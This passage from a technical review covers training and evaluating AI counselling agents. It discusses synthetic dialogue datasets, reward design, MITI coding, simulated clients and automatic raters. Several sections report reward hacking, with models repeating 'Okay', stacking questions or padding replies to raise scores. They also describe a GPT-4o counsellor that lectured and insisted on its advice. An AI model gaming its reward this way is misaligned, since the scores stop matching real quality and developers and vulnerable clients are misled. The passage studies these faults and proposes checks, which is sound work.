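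A more sensible approach would be to choose based on the client's last message. An agent could reflect until the client has said something specific enough to examine, ask questions while the answers add new facts, and return to reflecting when the answers get short or repetitive. None of these studies tested such a rule, but a developer could build one from parts they describe, such as PsyProbe's check for repeated questions. The agent would also need to recognize when the client has asked it a question. If the client asks, "Was that stupid?", it might reply, "I don't think it's stupid to want to avoid another silence like that. What were you hoping would happen when you told her?"

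## Training a model to listen and ask

A developer can write a rule like that into a prompt and try it the same day. The alternative is to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute the probability of each next token. That takes data, computing power and a way to tell when the training has gone wrong, so it makes sense to try a prompt first.

### When a prompt is enough

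A prompt often fixes a fault that the developer can name. GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response until Qi's instructions asked for one. Prompting can also reduce how often a model repeats the same conversational moves from turn to turn. One prompt from Zhan and colleagues defined ten moves, such as validation, advice and questioning, and listed the ones the model had already used. With this prompt, the chance that a small model (Qwen3 4B) repeated a move fell from 0.57 to 0.40. Their training method lowered it to 0.42. On an even smaller model, the prompt reduced repetition but the training didn't.

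Training makes more sense when the model has to be small, for example so that a clinic can keep conversations on its own computers, or when the agent has to reply quickly. CAMI, the motivational interviewing agent that runs a series of prompts before each reply, took 33 seconds per turn on GPT-4o, while an agent guided by the small trained model MIThinker took five. Training can also help with behaviour that is hard to describe, such as when to stop reflecting and ask. But none of the studies in this section compared its trained model with a well-prompted leading model from 2026, so they don't show whether training is worthwhile for a developer who has access to one.

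### Imitation and reward

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, which for a counselling agent are dialogues. For each counsellor turn, the software gives the model the preceding dialogue and adjusts its weights to make the counsellor's actual reply more probable. The model learns whatever the replies have in common, including their length, how often they end in a question and how soon they turn to advice.

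This method treats the reply in the data as the only right answer, although a counsellor usually has several good ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a right answer. The model writes several replies to the same message, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes replies that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose four replies to the client who froze in a meeting score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the first reply becomes more probable and the last two less so. If the program rewards the wrong qualities in a reply, the model will learn them.

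### Where the dialogues come from

Real counselling transcripts are private, so developers mostly train on dialogues written by a language model. The methods differ in what that model starts from.

*SMILE* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite questions and answers from a Chinese mental health forum as 55,165 dialogues. Using real posts made the dialogues much more varied than asking ChatGPT to invent them. But people had to tell their whole story in the post, and the answers contained advice from the start, so splitting these exchanges into turns doesn't show how a counsellor would have drawn the story out. The dialogues are also short, with an average of 5.7 turns, compared with an average of 31 in the 50 real text counselling sessions that the researchers collected.

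Three professional counsellors compared replies at 100 moments from those real sessions. They usually preferred the fine-tuned model's reply to one from the same model without fine-tuning, and preferred it to the human counsellor's actual reply 36% of the time. In the published example, a client says a breakup hurts. The model without fine-tuning reflects, interprets and proposes solutions over two paragraphs, while the fine-tuned model offers a sentence of sympathy and asks to hear more. The fine-tuned model's reply is better, but a model that learned only this pattern would soon sound formulaic.

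Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CPsyCoun*, started from 3,134 reports by counsellors on finished cases, written in the third person and without dialogue. A model playing a supervisor turned each report into a counselling note with a plan. The same model, playing the counsellor, then wrote a conversation from the report and the note. GPT-4 rated these dialogues 53% higher for professionalism and 30% higher for authenticity than dialogues written in one step.

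The reports supply real cases and seven schools of therapy, but the model invents every spoken line and has to fit a whole course of counselling into about nine exchanges. *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) reprints one of the resulting dialogues. A client is upset about a quarrel over shares in a friend's restaurant and, by the third message, mentions having once thought about suicide. The counsellor asks how the client feels now and moves on. A few turns later, the counsellor asks what the client hopes for in an ideal marriage, though nobody had mentioned marriage.

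### Dialogues written to a diagram

CBT counsellors often draw a diagram of how a client's beliefs lead to their reactions. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DiaCBT*, used a version with six parts. For the client who froze, it might read:

- Core belief: "I'm inadequate."
- Intermediate belief: "Competent people don't freeze."
- Situation: ten seconds of silence in a budget meeting.
- Automatic thought: "Everyone knows I'm incompetent."
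- Emotion: shame.
- Behaviour: getting out of the next presentation.

A model wrote both sides of the conversation from such a diagram, using excerpts from real CBT transcripts as examples. Annotators checked the results and kept 2,613 of 3,600 segments. The finished set has 108 cases of five sessions each, with about 53 messages per session. Unlike a forum post, the diagram gives the counsellor something to discover. But because one model writes both parts, the simulated client may give up the belief more readily than a real one would.

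Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these dialogues and had it counsel 140 clients played by GPT-4o. They compared it with the same model without fine-tuning, which had a prompt telling it to answer as a CBT counsellor:

| Average per conversation | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Length of an agent message | 61 | 31 |
| Length of a client message | 47 | 49 |
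| Questions from the agent | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| In-depth questions from the agent | 2.8 | 7.4 |

The paper's text gives the lengths in words, but its table has no unit and its training-data statistics are in tokens, so the ratios are safer to rely on than the figures. Based on length multiplied by turns, the fine-tuned agent wrote about as much as the prompted one (roughly 375 against 410), while the client wrote nearly twice as much with the fine-tuned agent (roughly 600 against 310). Questions per turn rose only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.75, so most of the extra questions come from the longer conversation. The kind of question changed more, with in-depth questions rising from 62% to 82% of the total.

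Zhou and colleagues count more turns as better, but a long conversation can also mean that the agent is making no progress. The simulated client in this test could end the session by saying goodbye, but it had none of the outside reasons to leave that a real client might have. Clients' positive feelings rose more with the fine-tuned agent, while their negative feelings fell slightly less. Human judges preferred it overall to another trained CBT agent, CAMEL, by 88 conversations to 34, but found CAMEL's replies more relevant.

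### Clients who are too easy

Model-written dialogues also teach an agent what to expect from clients. Qi and Inaba had a model label what each client message was doing in several collections, including KokoroChat's role-played sessions:

| Share of client messages | KokoroChat | SMILE | CPsyCoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers and signals such as "mm" | 25.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Resistance | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
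| Requests, usually for advice | 1.3% | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| Positive feelings | 2.7% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The labels are rough, because two people who checked a sample agreed with the model only moderately, but the gaps are wide. Clients in KokoroChat also start with brief messages and write more as the session goes on, whereas the synthetic clients write most at the beginning. An agent trained on the synthetic clients gets almost no practice responding to replies like "I guess" or "I don't see how that helps". The counsellors in these collections hardly ever give minimal responses either, as Qi found, and 44% of their messages in CPsyCoun end with a question mark.

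Qi and Inaba tried to repair this by planning the conversation before writing it. Their method, CounselTraj, works on dialogue acts, which are labels for what a message does, such as "open question", "reflection" or "resistance":

1. They took 1,006 long KokoroChat sessions with high scores from the client and labelled every message.
2. A model condensed each session into a brief dialogue like those in SMILE.
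3. They trained a planner, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, to predict the full sequence of acts from the brief version.
4. They ran the planner on existing synthetic dialogues, and a stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote a full session following each plan.

This produced 10,964 dialogues averaging 87 messages. In a smaller test, two AI judges gave the planned dialogues 4.24 out of 5, compared with 2.36 for the originals and 2.43 for versions that a model had simply lengthened. But dialogues written to a different client's plan scored 3.41, so more than half of the gain came from having any realistic sequence. When the researchers labelled the finished dialogues, only about 58% of the acts matched the plan in order.

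Three psychology undergraduates preferred the expanded dialogues to the originals in 71–76% of judgements. Dialogues from professional books beat the expanded ones in 46% of comparisons and lost in 28%, with the rest tied. CounselTrajLM, a model trained on the new data, scored higher overall than nine public Chinese counselling models. On single replies, it led in active listening and empathy but trailed the second-best model in open questions, guided questions and encouraging clients to explore. It seems to have learned more about listening than about asking from this data. A model trained on the question-heavy corpus behind the Socratic Inquiry Framework would probably learn more about asking.

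### Rewarding the thought

MIThinker is the small model that writes a private thought before each reply, and a larger model such as GPT-4o uses that thought to write the reply. Nobody records counsellors' thoughts, so Yang and colleagues had to reconstruct them. They asked GPT-4o to write a thought that could have led to each of the counsellor's replies in 110 good motivational interviewing sessions, all staged demonstrations. They kept a thought if it helped GPT-4o write a reply closer to the counsellor's than the one it wrote without the thought. Otherwise GPT-4o revised the thought, up to five times. This gave 31,444 thoughts. Experts checked a sample and judged 71–79% of the thoughts' assessments of the client's beliefs, wishes, intentions, emotions and trust to be accurate.

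Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model on these thoughts, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that adds three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Format: 1 if the thought contains every required part, otherwise 0.
- Alignment: the share of six items that match the reconstructed thought. Five are the assessments of the client and the sixth is the chosen strategy.
- Reasonableness: a score from a general-purpose model trained on human preferences about reasoning.

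With GPT-4o writing the replies, the agent made 0.28 reflections per question with only a basic prompt, 1.11 with the fine-tuned thinker and 1.17 after reinforcement learning. Almost all of the gain therefore came from imitation. A classifier with a test accuracy of just over 70% counted the reflections and questions, so the small gain from reinforcement learning may not be meaningful. The agent motivated 47% of simulated clients, compared with 32% for the basic prompt and 53% for CAMI.

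This reward is weak because it does not score the reply. For the client who froze, a thought could earn full marks for alignment by naming the right belief, identifying shame and choosing a complex reflection. The reward would be the same even if GPT-4o then wrote three reflections and a list of tips. The thinker could also learn to guess whichever emotion and strategy are most common in the data. The reasonableness score might not catch this, because a fluent argument can support a wrong guess.

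### Rewarding variety

Zhan and colleagues' method, MINT, does score the reply. Its reward adds a quality score to a novelty score. The quality score comes from a model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies, in which one reply was preferable to the other. For novelty, software labels the moves in each sentence and compares the mix with the mix in the previous reply:

novelty = Σ c(k) × log( c(k) / p(k) )

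Here c(k) is the share of move k in the current reply and p(k) is its share in the previous one. Adding 0.1 to every count keeps any share from being zero. If the previous reply contained one sentence of validation and one of advice, another reply with the same two moves scores 0, one with validation and a question scores 0.80, and one with a paraphrase and a question scores 1.60. Training then rescales both scores to a range of 0 to 1 within each group of eight candidate replies and adds them.

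These are the results for the 4B model, next to the human supporters whose conversations served as the test:

| Version | Words per reply | Empathy (1–5) | Encourages elaboration (1–5) | Chance of repeating a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 21 | 2.90 | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Basic prompt | 75 | 3.75 | 1.64 | 0.57 |
| Prompt listing moves already used | 73 | 3.78 | 1.93 | 0.40 |
| Trained on quality only | 205 | 4.62 | 4.85 | 0.67 |
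| Trained on quality and novelty (MINT) | 170 | 4.67 | 4.86 | 0.42 |
| Trained on quality and variety within a reply | 197 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 0.86 |

The quality reward produced most of the gain in empathy but made the model more repetitive. The novelty reward removed the repetition without lowering empathy. Prompting alone didn't do this at the same level of empathy. Unsolicited advice fell by 45% compared with the basic prompt.

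However, MINT's replies are more than twice as long as the prompted ones and eight times as long as the humans', even though training penalised replies above 200 tokens. An AI judge gave the empathy scores and rated the human supporters lowest. A developer who trusted these scores would conclude that supporters should write much more, but Qi's data on minimal responses suggest the opposite.

A model could also score well on novelty every time by alternating between two templates, because the formula compares each turn only with the one before it. A counsellor who reflected twice in a row would get no novelty reward the second time, although two reflections before a question are often good listening. Zhan and colleagues placed each test reply after the original human turns, so their results can't show whether MINT would alternate between templates in a conversation that included its own earlier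 replies.

The researchers also tried rewarding the model for using a variety of moves within each reply, and it put nearly nine of the ten moves into every message (last row of the table). Its replies became far more self-centred (4.23 out of 5, up from 1.08), probably because sharing personal experience is one of the ten moves.

### Scores that rise while replies get worse

Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score in a way that doesn't improve the result, or makes it worse. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found it in a counselling model. Their reward had a better basis than most because it came from a model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward kept rising through 200 rounds of training, but the counselling model's score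 on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. Meanwhile, the share of replies starting with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%, and the model picked up other habits, such as stacked, multi-part questions. Psychologists comparing two single replies have no reason to mark one down for starting with "Okay", which is harmless when it happens once.

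They remedied this by adding penalties during training. Every five rounds, another model read 32 replies, looked for habits that seemed to raise the reward and wrote a rule against any it found. A judge then took half a point off for each rule that a reply broke. With the penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. Training over several turns with a simulated client didn't prevent reward hacking, and neither did retraining the reward model on the habits they had found.

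Other rewards allow other shortcuts. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) rewards replies that are similar in meaning to the client's message, so a reply that repeats the client's self-criticism, such as "You froze in the meeting, so everyone knows you're incompetent", would score very well. The developers combine this score with others to limit the problem. *Doctor-R1* (2025), a system for medical interviews, learned early in training to repeat empathetic statements with little content because they raised its empathy score. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small AI judge produced very long replies and needless clarifying questions, and a length-based reward just led to new tricks. The same tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which was too expensive to train with.

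Rewarding a client's improvement can encourage an agent to reassure the client and then hurry on. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes a reward that rises or falls by up to one point with a simulated client's mood. Moving to the next stage of counselling earns half a point, or 2.5 points if the client's mood is above 70. When the client who froze mentions that two colleagues looked at each other, staying with that painful detail would probably lower the agent's reward. According to *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in CBT dialogues, researchers have done little to check whether such rewards capture the long-term goals of therapy.

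### Choosing data, reward and checks

A developer who has read this far could proceed as follows:

1. Start with a prompt, and keep a set of test conversations that includes moments calling for opposite behaviour, such as a client who has paused and a client who has asked a direct question. Train only if the same fault survives several rewrites, or if the model has to be small or fast.
2. Choose data that contain the missing behaviour. Dialogues like DiaCBT's suit an agent that needs to ask better questions about beliefs, and planned ones like CounselTraj's suit an agent that has to sustain a long session. SMILE and CPsyCoun are more useful as a source of varied problems than as models of how a session goes.
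3. Before training, count the turns per dialogue, the client's short answers and refusals, and the share of counsellor messages that end in a question. If the figures are far from those in human sessions, replan the dialogues or mix in role-played ones.
4. Fine-tune first, and add a reward only for a fault that remains. The reward should score the reply itself, in the light of several earlier turns and not just the last one.
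5. Try to cheat the reward by hand. Give it an echo of the client's message, a paragraph of reassurance, a reply with four questions and a good two-word reply. If any of the first three beats a sensible reflection, or the last one always loses, change the reward.
6. During training, track a measure that plays no part in the reward, and go back to an earlier version if it falls while the reward rises. Read the highest-scoring conversations too, since shortcuts collect there. The Doctor-R1 team read about 50 a day.
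7. Before release, run whole conversations against the best prompted version of the original model, and repeat any crisis and safety tests that the original passed, because training can change replies that the developer never meant to touch.

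## Coding transcripts and using automatic raters

After running whole conversations with two versions of an agent, a developer has to score them. The usual tool is the MITI, the coding manual for motivational interviewing (MI). Coding by hand is slow and requires trained people, so many developers use an automatic rater, a language model that scores the transcripts. Many also use a simulated client instead of a person. Both substitutes can make an agent look better than it is.

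### What the coder does

Under the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), the coder first writes down a change goal, which must be a behaviour, then listens to a random 20-minute segment of the session. For the client who froze, "presenting again" would qualify, but "no longer believing I'm incompetent" would not, because it is a change in thinking. Much Socratic questioning therefore can't be assessed with the MITI.

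The coder gives the whole stretch four marks from 1 to 5, starting each at 3 and moving up or down. The technical score is the average of two marks, one for how well the counsellor encourages the client's own arguments for change and one for how well the counsellor avoids dwelling on the arguments against it. The relational score is the average of the other two, partnership and empathy, where warmth and sympathy don't count towards empathy.

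The coder also tallies ten kinds of behaviour, including questions, simple and complex reflections, affirmations, persuasion and confrontation. Two figures come from these tallies. The complex-reflection share is the number of complex reflections divided by all reflections, and the reflection-to-question ratio is the number of reflections divided by the number of questions. The manual suggests these thresholds:

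| Measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Relational score | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical score | 3 | 4 |
| Complex-reflection share | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1 | 2 |

Moyers and colleagues say that the thresholds come from expert opinion and that they have no data to validate them. Developers often quote the thresholds without this warning.

### Nine replies, coded

Suppose the client who froze talks to the agent again after pulling out of next month's presentation, and the coder sets "presenting again" as the goal. The client says that pulling out was a relief, that they miss explaining the numbers, and that they did answer their manager's question about March. The agent gives nine replies in all:

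| Agent's reply | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay." | None | It only signals listening. |
| "Pulling out was a relief." | Simple reflection | It repeats the client. |
| "It was a relief, and you've lost something by it. What do you miss?" | Complex reflection, question | The loss is a guess. |
| "You miss explaining the numbers." | Simple reflection | It repeats the client. |
| "You'd like that back. You're tired of ducking out. It's the six faces you dread." | Complex reflection | Three reflections in one reply count once. |
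| "What would make it easier? A shorter slot? Someone beside you?" | Question | Three questions also count once. |
| "You'd just frozen, and you still answered her. That took nerve." | Affirmation | Affirmation takes priority over reflection. |
| "You mentioned the chair earlier. Has the chair said anything since?" | Question | The first sentence only sets up the question. |
| "You should offer to present one page." | Persuasion | It gives advice without asking permission. |

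The coder counts four reflections, two of them complex, and three questions. The complex-reflection share is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and the reflection-to-question ratio is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3. If the full 20 minutes contained 12 reflections, 7 of them complex, and 8 questions, the figures would be 58% and 1.5. Under the manual's thresholds, the share would be good and the ratio fair.

These figures can change without the agent listening any better or worse. If the agent in the 20-minute example had said "I see" instead of three of its simple reflections, it would have made 9 reflections, and 7 would still be complex. Its complex-reflection share would rise to 78% and its ratio would fall to 1.1.

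The counting rules also limit an agent's score. Each reply counts for at most one reflection and one question, so an agent that reflects and then asks in every reply gets a ratio of exactly 1, however good its reflections are. To reach 2, it has to leave questions out of at least half its replies. An agent that followed Kiuchi and colleagues' listen-back rule, with two reflections before every question, would reach 2.

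### Ten models and a psychiatrist

In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, researchers at India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro Sciences used the full manual to test ten models on two sets of transcripts. For the first set, they wrote 96 short conversations about alcohol or tobacco, based on training videos and remembered clients, and a psychiatrist rewrote the counsellor's lines with no time limit. The second set consisted of 34 recorded sessions between a psychiatrist and patients in treatment for substance use. These sessions were longer, with a median of about 64 counsellor turns, compared with 12 in the first set.

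Each model wrote a replacement for every counsellor turn from early in the conversation onwards. Its prompt explained MI at length. Before each reply, it received the original conversation between the human counsellor and the client up to that point.

On the written transcripts, eight of the ten models were at least fair on all four measures. The ratio gave them the most trouble, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, both from Google, had a median above 2. The researchers then ran those two and Grok 3, from xAI, on the real sessions:

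| Measure on the 34 real sessions | Psychiatrist | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex-reflection share | 39% | 96% or more |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |

The models also scored above 4 on the technical and relational marks. In a ranking that combined the four MITI measures with a penalty for long replies, Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7. The penalty counted for only a fifth of the ranking, so a model could easily offset it by doing well on the MITI measures.

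By these figures, an addiction psychiatrist falls just short of the "fair" threshold for complex reflections, while three chatbots score almost twice the "good" threshold. But the researchers call the chatbots' share of complex reflections unnaturally high.

The hand coding was fairly reliable. Two coders, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, agreed closely on how many questions and complex reflections each transcript contained, but poorly on rarer behaviours such as asking for the client's consent. In 15 of the 100 test transcripts, a model had deliberately lectured the client, and such obvious cases raise agreement. The psychiatrist had also written the human counsellor's lines in the first set, and may have recognised them even though the researchers hid who had written each transcript.

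### The advantage of frozen replies

The client's replies stayed the same whatever the model said. An excerpt from one real session shows why this matters. A patient describes his father gulping down spirits in the morning, and the psychiatrist asks whether he hadn't wanted to do that himself. The patient says no, he was more interested in sport and didn't smoke or drink until he had graduated, and the psychiatrist replies, "Okay."

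When Gemini took the psychiatrist's place, it reflected on how disturbing the sight must have been instead of asking that question. The patient might have answered Gemini differently, but the transcript continued with his answer to the psychiatrist. Gemini then reflected that he had consciously chosen to take up sport instead of alcohol. Under the MITI's rules, the psychiatrist gets one question and no credit for "Okay", while Gemini gets two complex reflections, the second about a fact that the psychiatrist's question had brought out.

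Counsellors have to ask for facts before they can reflect them. A model tested on fixed client replies is given those facts without asking, which raises its ratio of reflections to questions. The researchers also point out that "yeah" can help a client more than a complex reflection, yet it receives no code. Qi found that automatic raters also give short replies lower scores, so neither method credits an agent for saying little.

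Under the frozen design, the models also had no access to their own earlier replies. This may partly explain why nearly every Grok 3 reply in the published excerpts opens with "It sounds like". The scores don't account for this repetition because coders count each reply separately.

### Could psychiatrists tell?

Two other psychiatrists read the 96 written transcripts in three versions each (human, Gemini and Gemma) and guessed whether the counsellor was a person or a model. They were right 56% of the time. The researchers had told them that two thirds of the transcripts came from models, so they could have scored 67% by answering "model" every time. They guessed "model" for 57% of Gemini's transcripts, 60% of Gemma's and 51% of the human ones, and hardly agreed with each other.

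The psychiatrists couldn't tell the human and model texts apart, but the psychiatrist who wrote the human lines had polished them with no time limit, and they ran to about 20 words per turn. The researchers didn't repeat the test on the real sessions, where a human who mostly said things like "Okay" and "No dilution?" would have been easy to pick out from models writing up to 46 words at a time. The test therefore shows that models can imitate a psychiatrist's polished writing, but it doesn't show that they can imitate how a psychiatrist talks to a patient.

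### When the model leads the session

Scores are lower when a model has to hold the whole conversation. Candice Oster and colleagues at Flinders University in Australia had GPT-4o talk for 45 minutes with people acting as patients. According to the university's *Can AI coach us to a healthier future?* (2025), the model began with complex reflections and affirmations and avoided confrontation. Later it spent long stretches telling the patients what to do, using bulleted lists, tried to end the conversation, and insisted on its advice when they reacted badly to it.

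Kiuchi and colleagues' 18 Japanese sessions, in which a model played the client, also scored lower. The figures below combine their 15 experts' average marks in the way the MITI does:

| Who led the conversation | Technical | Relational |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with actors (Oster and colleagues) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo, one-line prompt (Kiuchi and colleagues) | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo, listen-back prompt (Kiuchi and colleagues) | 3.3 | 3.2 |
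| Claude 3 Opus, listen-back prompt (Kiuchi and colleagues) | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Three models with frozen replies (the Indian benchmark) | above 4 | above 4 |

None of the models that led a session reached the fair threshold of 3.5 for the relational score. Having to lead the session is only one possible reason. The models in the first four rows are also older, Oster and colleagues used a simple prompt, and Kiuchi and colleagues' experts had no formal training as MITI coders. None of these studies tested the difference directly by having one current model, with the same prompt, both fill in frozen transcripts and talk to people. However, the decline that Oster and colleagues saw over 45 minutes could not have appeared in frozen transcripts, because the psychiatrist had kept those conversations on course.

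### Simulated clients who give in

Live sessions with people are slow and expensive, and an untested agent could harm real clients. Simulated clients avoid these problems, but they agree too easily. In the Japanese study, experts rated the simulated clients 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness and described them as compliant, formal and repetitive, with little resistance.

The lack of client resistance distorts the MITI score for softening sustain talk. Counsellors show this skill when clients argue against change, but the manual allows a high score even if the client never does, as long as the counsellor didn't provoke such arguments. When clients hardly argued, the experts' average scores were around 3, where the coder starts, and they disagreed almost completely about which sessions deserved more. Four automatic raters mostly gave scores above 4. A high score is therefore weak evidence of the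 skill unless the client in the transcript pushed back.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, measured how much easy clients flatter a bad agent. They took 83 profiles from real smokers' conversations with an earlier chatbot. Each profile lists the person's background, reasons to quit, obstacles, and steps they might take. An ordinary simulated client gets the whole profile at the start. In the researchers' version, Evoke-Sim, software controls what the client can say:

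1. At first the model playing the client sees only the background. The software releases at most one further item per turn, and only if the agent asks about that kind of thing.
2. The client has to voice both a reason to quit and an obstacle before the conversation can move on.
3. Next, the client's recent remarks have to lean clearly towards change. Only then will the client discuss next steps and possibly commit to quitting.
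4. If the agent argues or lectures, the client refuses to open up or defends smoking. If the agent pushes for a commitment three times too early, or the client's remarks turn mostly against change, the client leaves.

Three agents, all running on GPT-5.2, then talked to both kinds of client. The first was told to confront and persuade, the opposite of MI. The second used a standard MI prompt. The third used the same prompt plus live information about the client's state, including its current stage.

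| Agent | Ordinary clients who committed | Evoke-Sim clients who committed | Complex-reflection share with Evoke-Sim | Ratio with Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 68% | 0.17 |
| Standard MI prompt | 94% | 23% | 96% | 0.90 |
| MI prompt plus client's state | 100% | 99% | 86% | 0.63 |

With ordinary simulated clients, a confrontational agent did nearly as well as one using motivational interviewing. It scored 3.94 out of 5 for cultivating change talk because the clients gave arguments for quitting whatever it said. With Evoke-Sim, its score fell to 1.06, but its share of complex reflections was still well above the manual's threshold for "good". Judged on that share alone, an agent that argues with its clients would pass.

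The standard MI agent scored higher than the third agent on both the complex-reflection share and the ratio, yet it got a commitment from far fewer clients. This doesn't show that the third agent would do four times as well with real smokers, because that agent could see part of what the simulated client was tracking. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the client's rules from MI theory, so a high score means that an agent follows the theory, but real smokers may not behave as the theory predicts.

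Simulated clients also invent facts. A language model checked each client message for facts that weren't in the client's profile, and flagged 7% of the real smokers' messages, 55% of the ordinary simulated clients' and 47% of Evoke-Sim's. A client that invents facts can confirm almost any guess the counsellor makes. For example, it might respond to "You've felt like a fraud your whole career" with a made-up story about university.

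Rules from practising psychologists make simulated clients more lifelike, but only slightly more difficult. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues built 500 Chinese simulated clients from published case reports. Ten psychologists chatted with the clients and wrote rules for each one, such as rejecting suggestions stubbornly at first and revealing helplessness only later. Software checks every reply against the rules and rewrites any that break them. Two professionals compared 50 clients with and without the rules on a 7-point scale. Authenticity rose from 5.85 to 6.25. Clients scored lowest on challenging the counsellor, where the score rose from 3.83 to 4.08.

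The variety of the clients was more useful than their realism. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested generally did worse with clients who were emotionally unstable or low in openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness. They kept telling the unstable clients to calm down, and they gave hesitant clients tasks before addressing their sense of helplessness. An average over mostly cooperative clients would hide these weaknesses.

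### Consistent and too generous

Kiuchi and colleagues also gave their 18 transcripts to four automatic raters: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Each rater scored every transcript three times on the four MITI marks and on overall quality, a mark the researchers had added. These are the results for GPT-4-turbo's sessions, where the one-line and listen-back prompts can be compared directly:

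| Rater | Overall, one-line | Overall, listen-back | Partnership, one-line | Partnership, listen-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |

All four raters gave overall marks that were far too high, but a developer can correct for this by comparing versions instead of relying on the score itself. The more serious problem is that three of the four gave the listen-back sessions a lower overall mark than the one-line sessions, although the experts clearly preferred the listen-back sessions. The difference was tiny for Claude Opus, but a developer who relied on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 would have kept the worse prompt.

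On partnership, all four models agreed with the experts about which prompt was better, and Claude Opus's scores almost matched theirs. The manual describes what each partnership score looks like, from a counsellor who acts as the expert throughout to one who lets the client shape the session. "Overall quality" depends more on the rater's taste. In explaining their scores, the models often praised a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained that the replies were too directive. Automatic raters are therefore probably safer to use with one narrow, well-described question at a time.

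Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. The raters' partnership scores hardly changed between runs (reliability of 0.90 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect). But GPT-5.5 was consistent partly because it gave every listen-back session a 4 each for partnership, empathy and cultivating change talk in every run. Those scores can't help a developer find the weakest of six sessions.

Human experts often disagree with each other. The reliability of a single expert's marks was 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales, and averaging the panel's marks raised it to about 0.8. A developer who checks an automatic rater against one counsellor is therefore mostly measuring agreement with that counsellor's personal taste. A check needs the average marks of several experts who score the same transcripts separately.

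Wang and colleagues got a closer match between automatic and human ratings with an older model, GPT-4o. It filled in three established questionnaires about the counselling relationship, empathy and counselling skills, and two psychologists did the same for 100 dialogues. The average scores were nearly identical (3.58 against 3.60 for the relationship, for example). The researchers report a consistency of 0.72 but don't name the statistic in the main text. The questionnaires contain many specific questions, which may explain why GPT-4o did better than the raters in the Japanese study, which gave a single overall mark. GPT-4o also rated its own counselling sessions, but DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored highest on all three questionnaires.

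### Choosing between two transcripts

Another way around the generosity problem is to ask which of two transcripts is better. In *ESC-Judge*, Madani and Srihari (2025) had pairs of agents talk to the same simulated client, then used a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, to pick the better conversation on nine points, three for each of Hill's stages of exploration, insight and action. Automatic raters can favour whichever transcript they read first, so the judge compared each pair in both orders, and the software recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed.

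The six agents were three models, each with and without Hill's guidelines in the prompt. The judge preferred the agents with the guidelines at every stage. The margin was smallest for the action stage, which makes sense because models give advice without being prompted to. The guidelines and the nine points in the judge's rubric come from the same textbook, so the comparison partly tests whether the judge can recognise its own rubric.

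Two PhD students compared 100 of the pairs on the same points. Excluding ties, the judge matched them in 24 of 28 decisions on exploration (86%), 24 of 29 on insight (83%) and 23 of 27 on action (85%). Random choices would have matched about half. With so few cases, the true rate for exploration could be anywhere from about two thirds to 95%.

The nine separate points involve more decisions, between 71 and 88 each, and show where the judge is weak:

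| What the judge compared | Match with the PhD students |
|---|---|
| Understanding the client's feelings | 91% |
| Encouraging the client to express emotion | 86% |
| Exploring thoughts and stories | 86% |
| Building trust before offering insight | 84% |
| Checking readiness for action and planning together | 77% |
| Gentle challenges and interpretations | 76% |
| Clarifying the change the client wants | 75% |
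| Brainstorming and weighing options | 72% |
| Noticing whether the client is ready for insight | 58% |

The judge did best on qualities it could find in the wording of a reply, such as empathy. It was little better than chance at detecting whether a client was ready to look at things differently, which depends on the whole conversation so far. An agent that asks Socratic questions has to make that judgement all the time. If it asks the client who froze about the evidence before they have finished describing the silence, the timing is wrong even if the question is excellent, and this judge would often miss that. Madani and Srihari advise developers to have trained professionals hold live sessions with an agent before release, partly because an automatic judge can overlook faults such as misreading a client's feelings. Automatic raters can also miss safety faults.

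## Having expert counsellors judge the agent

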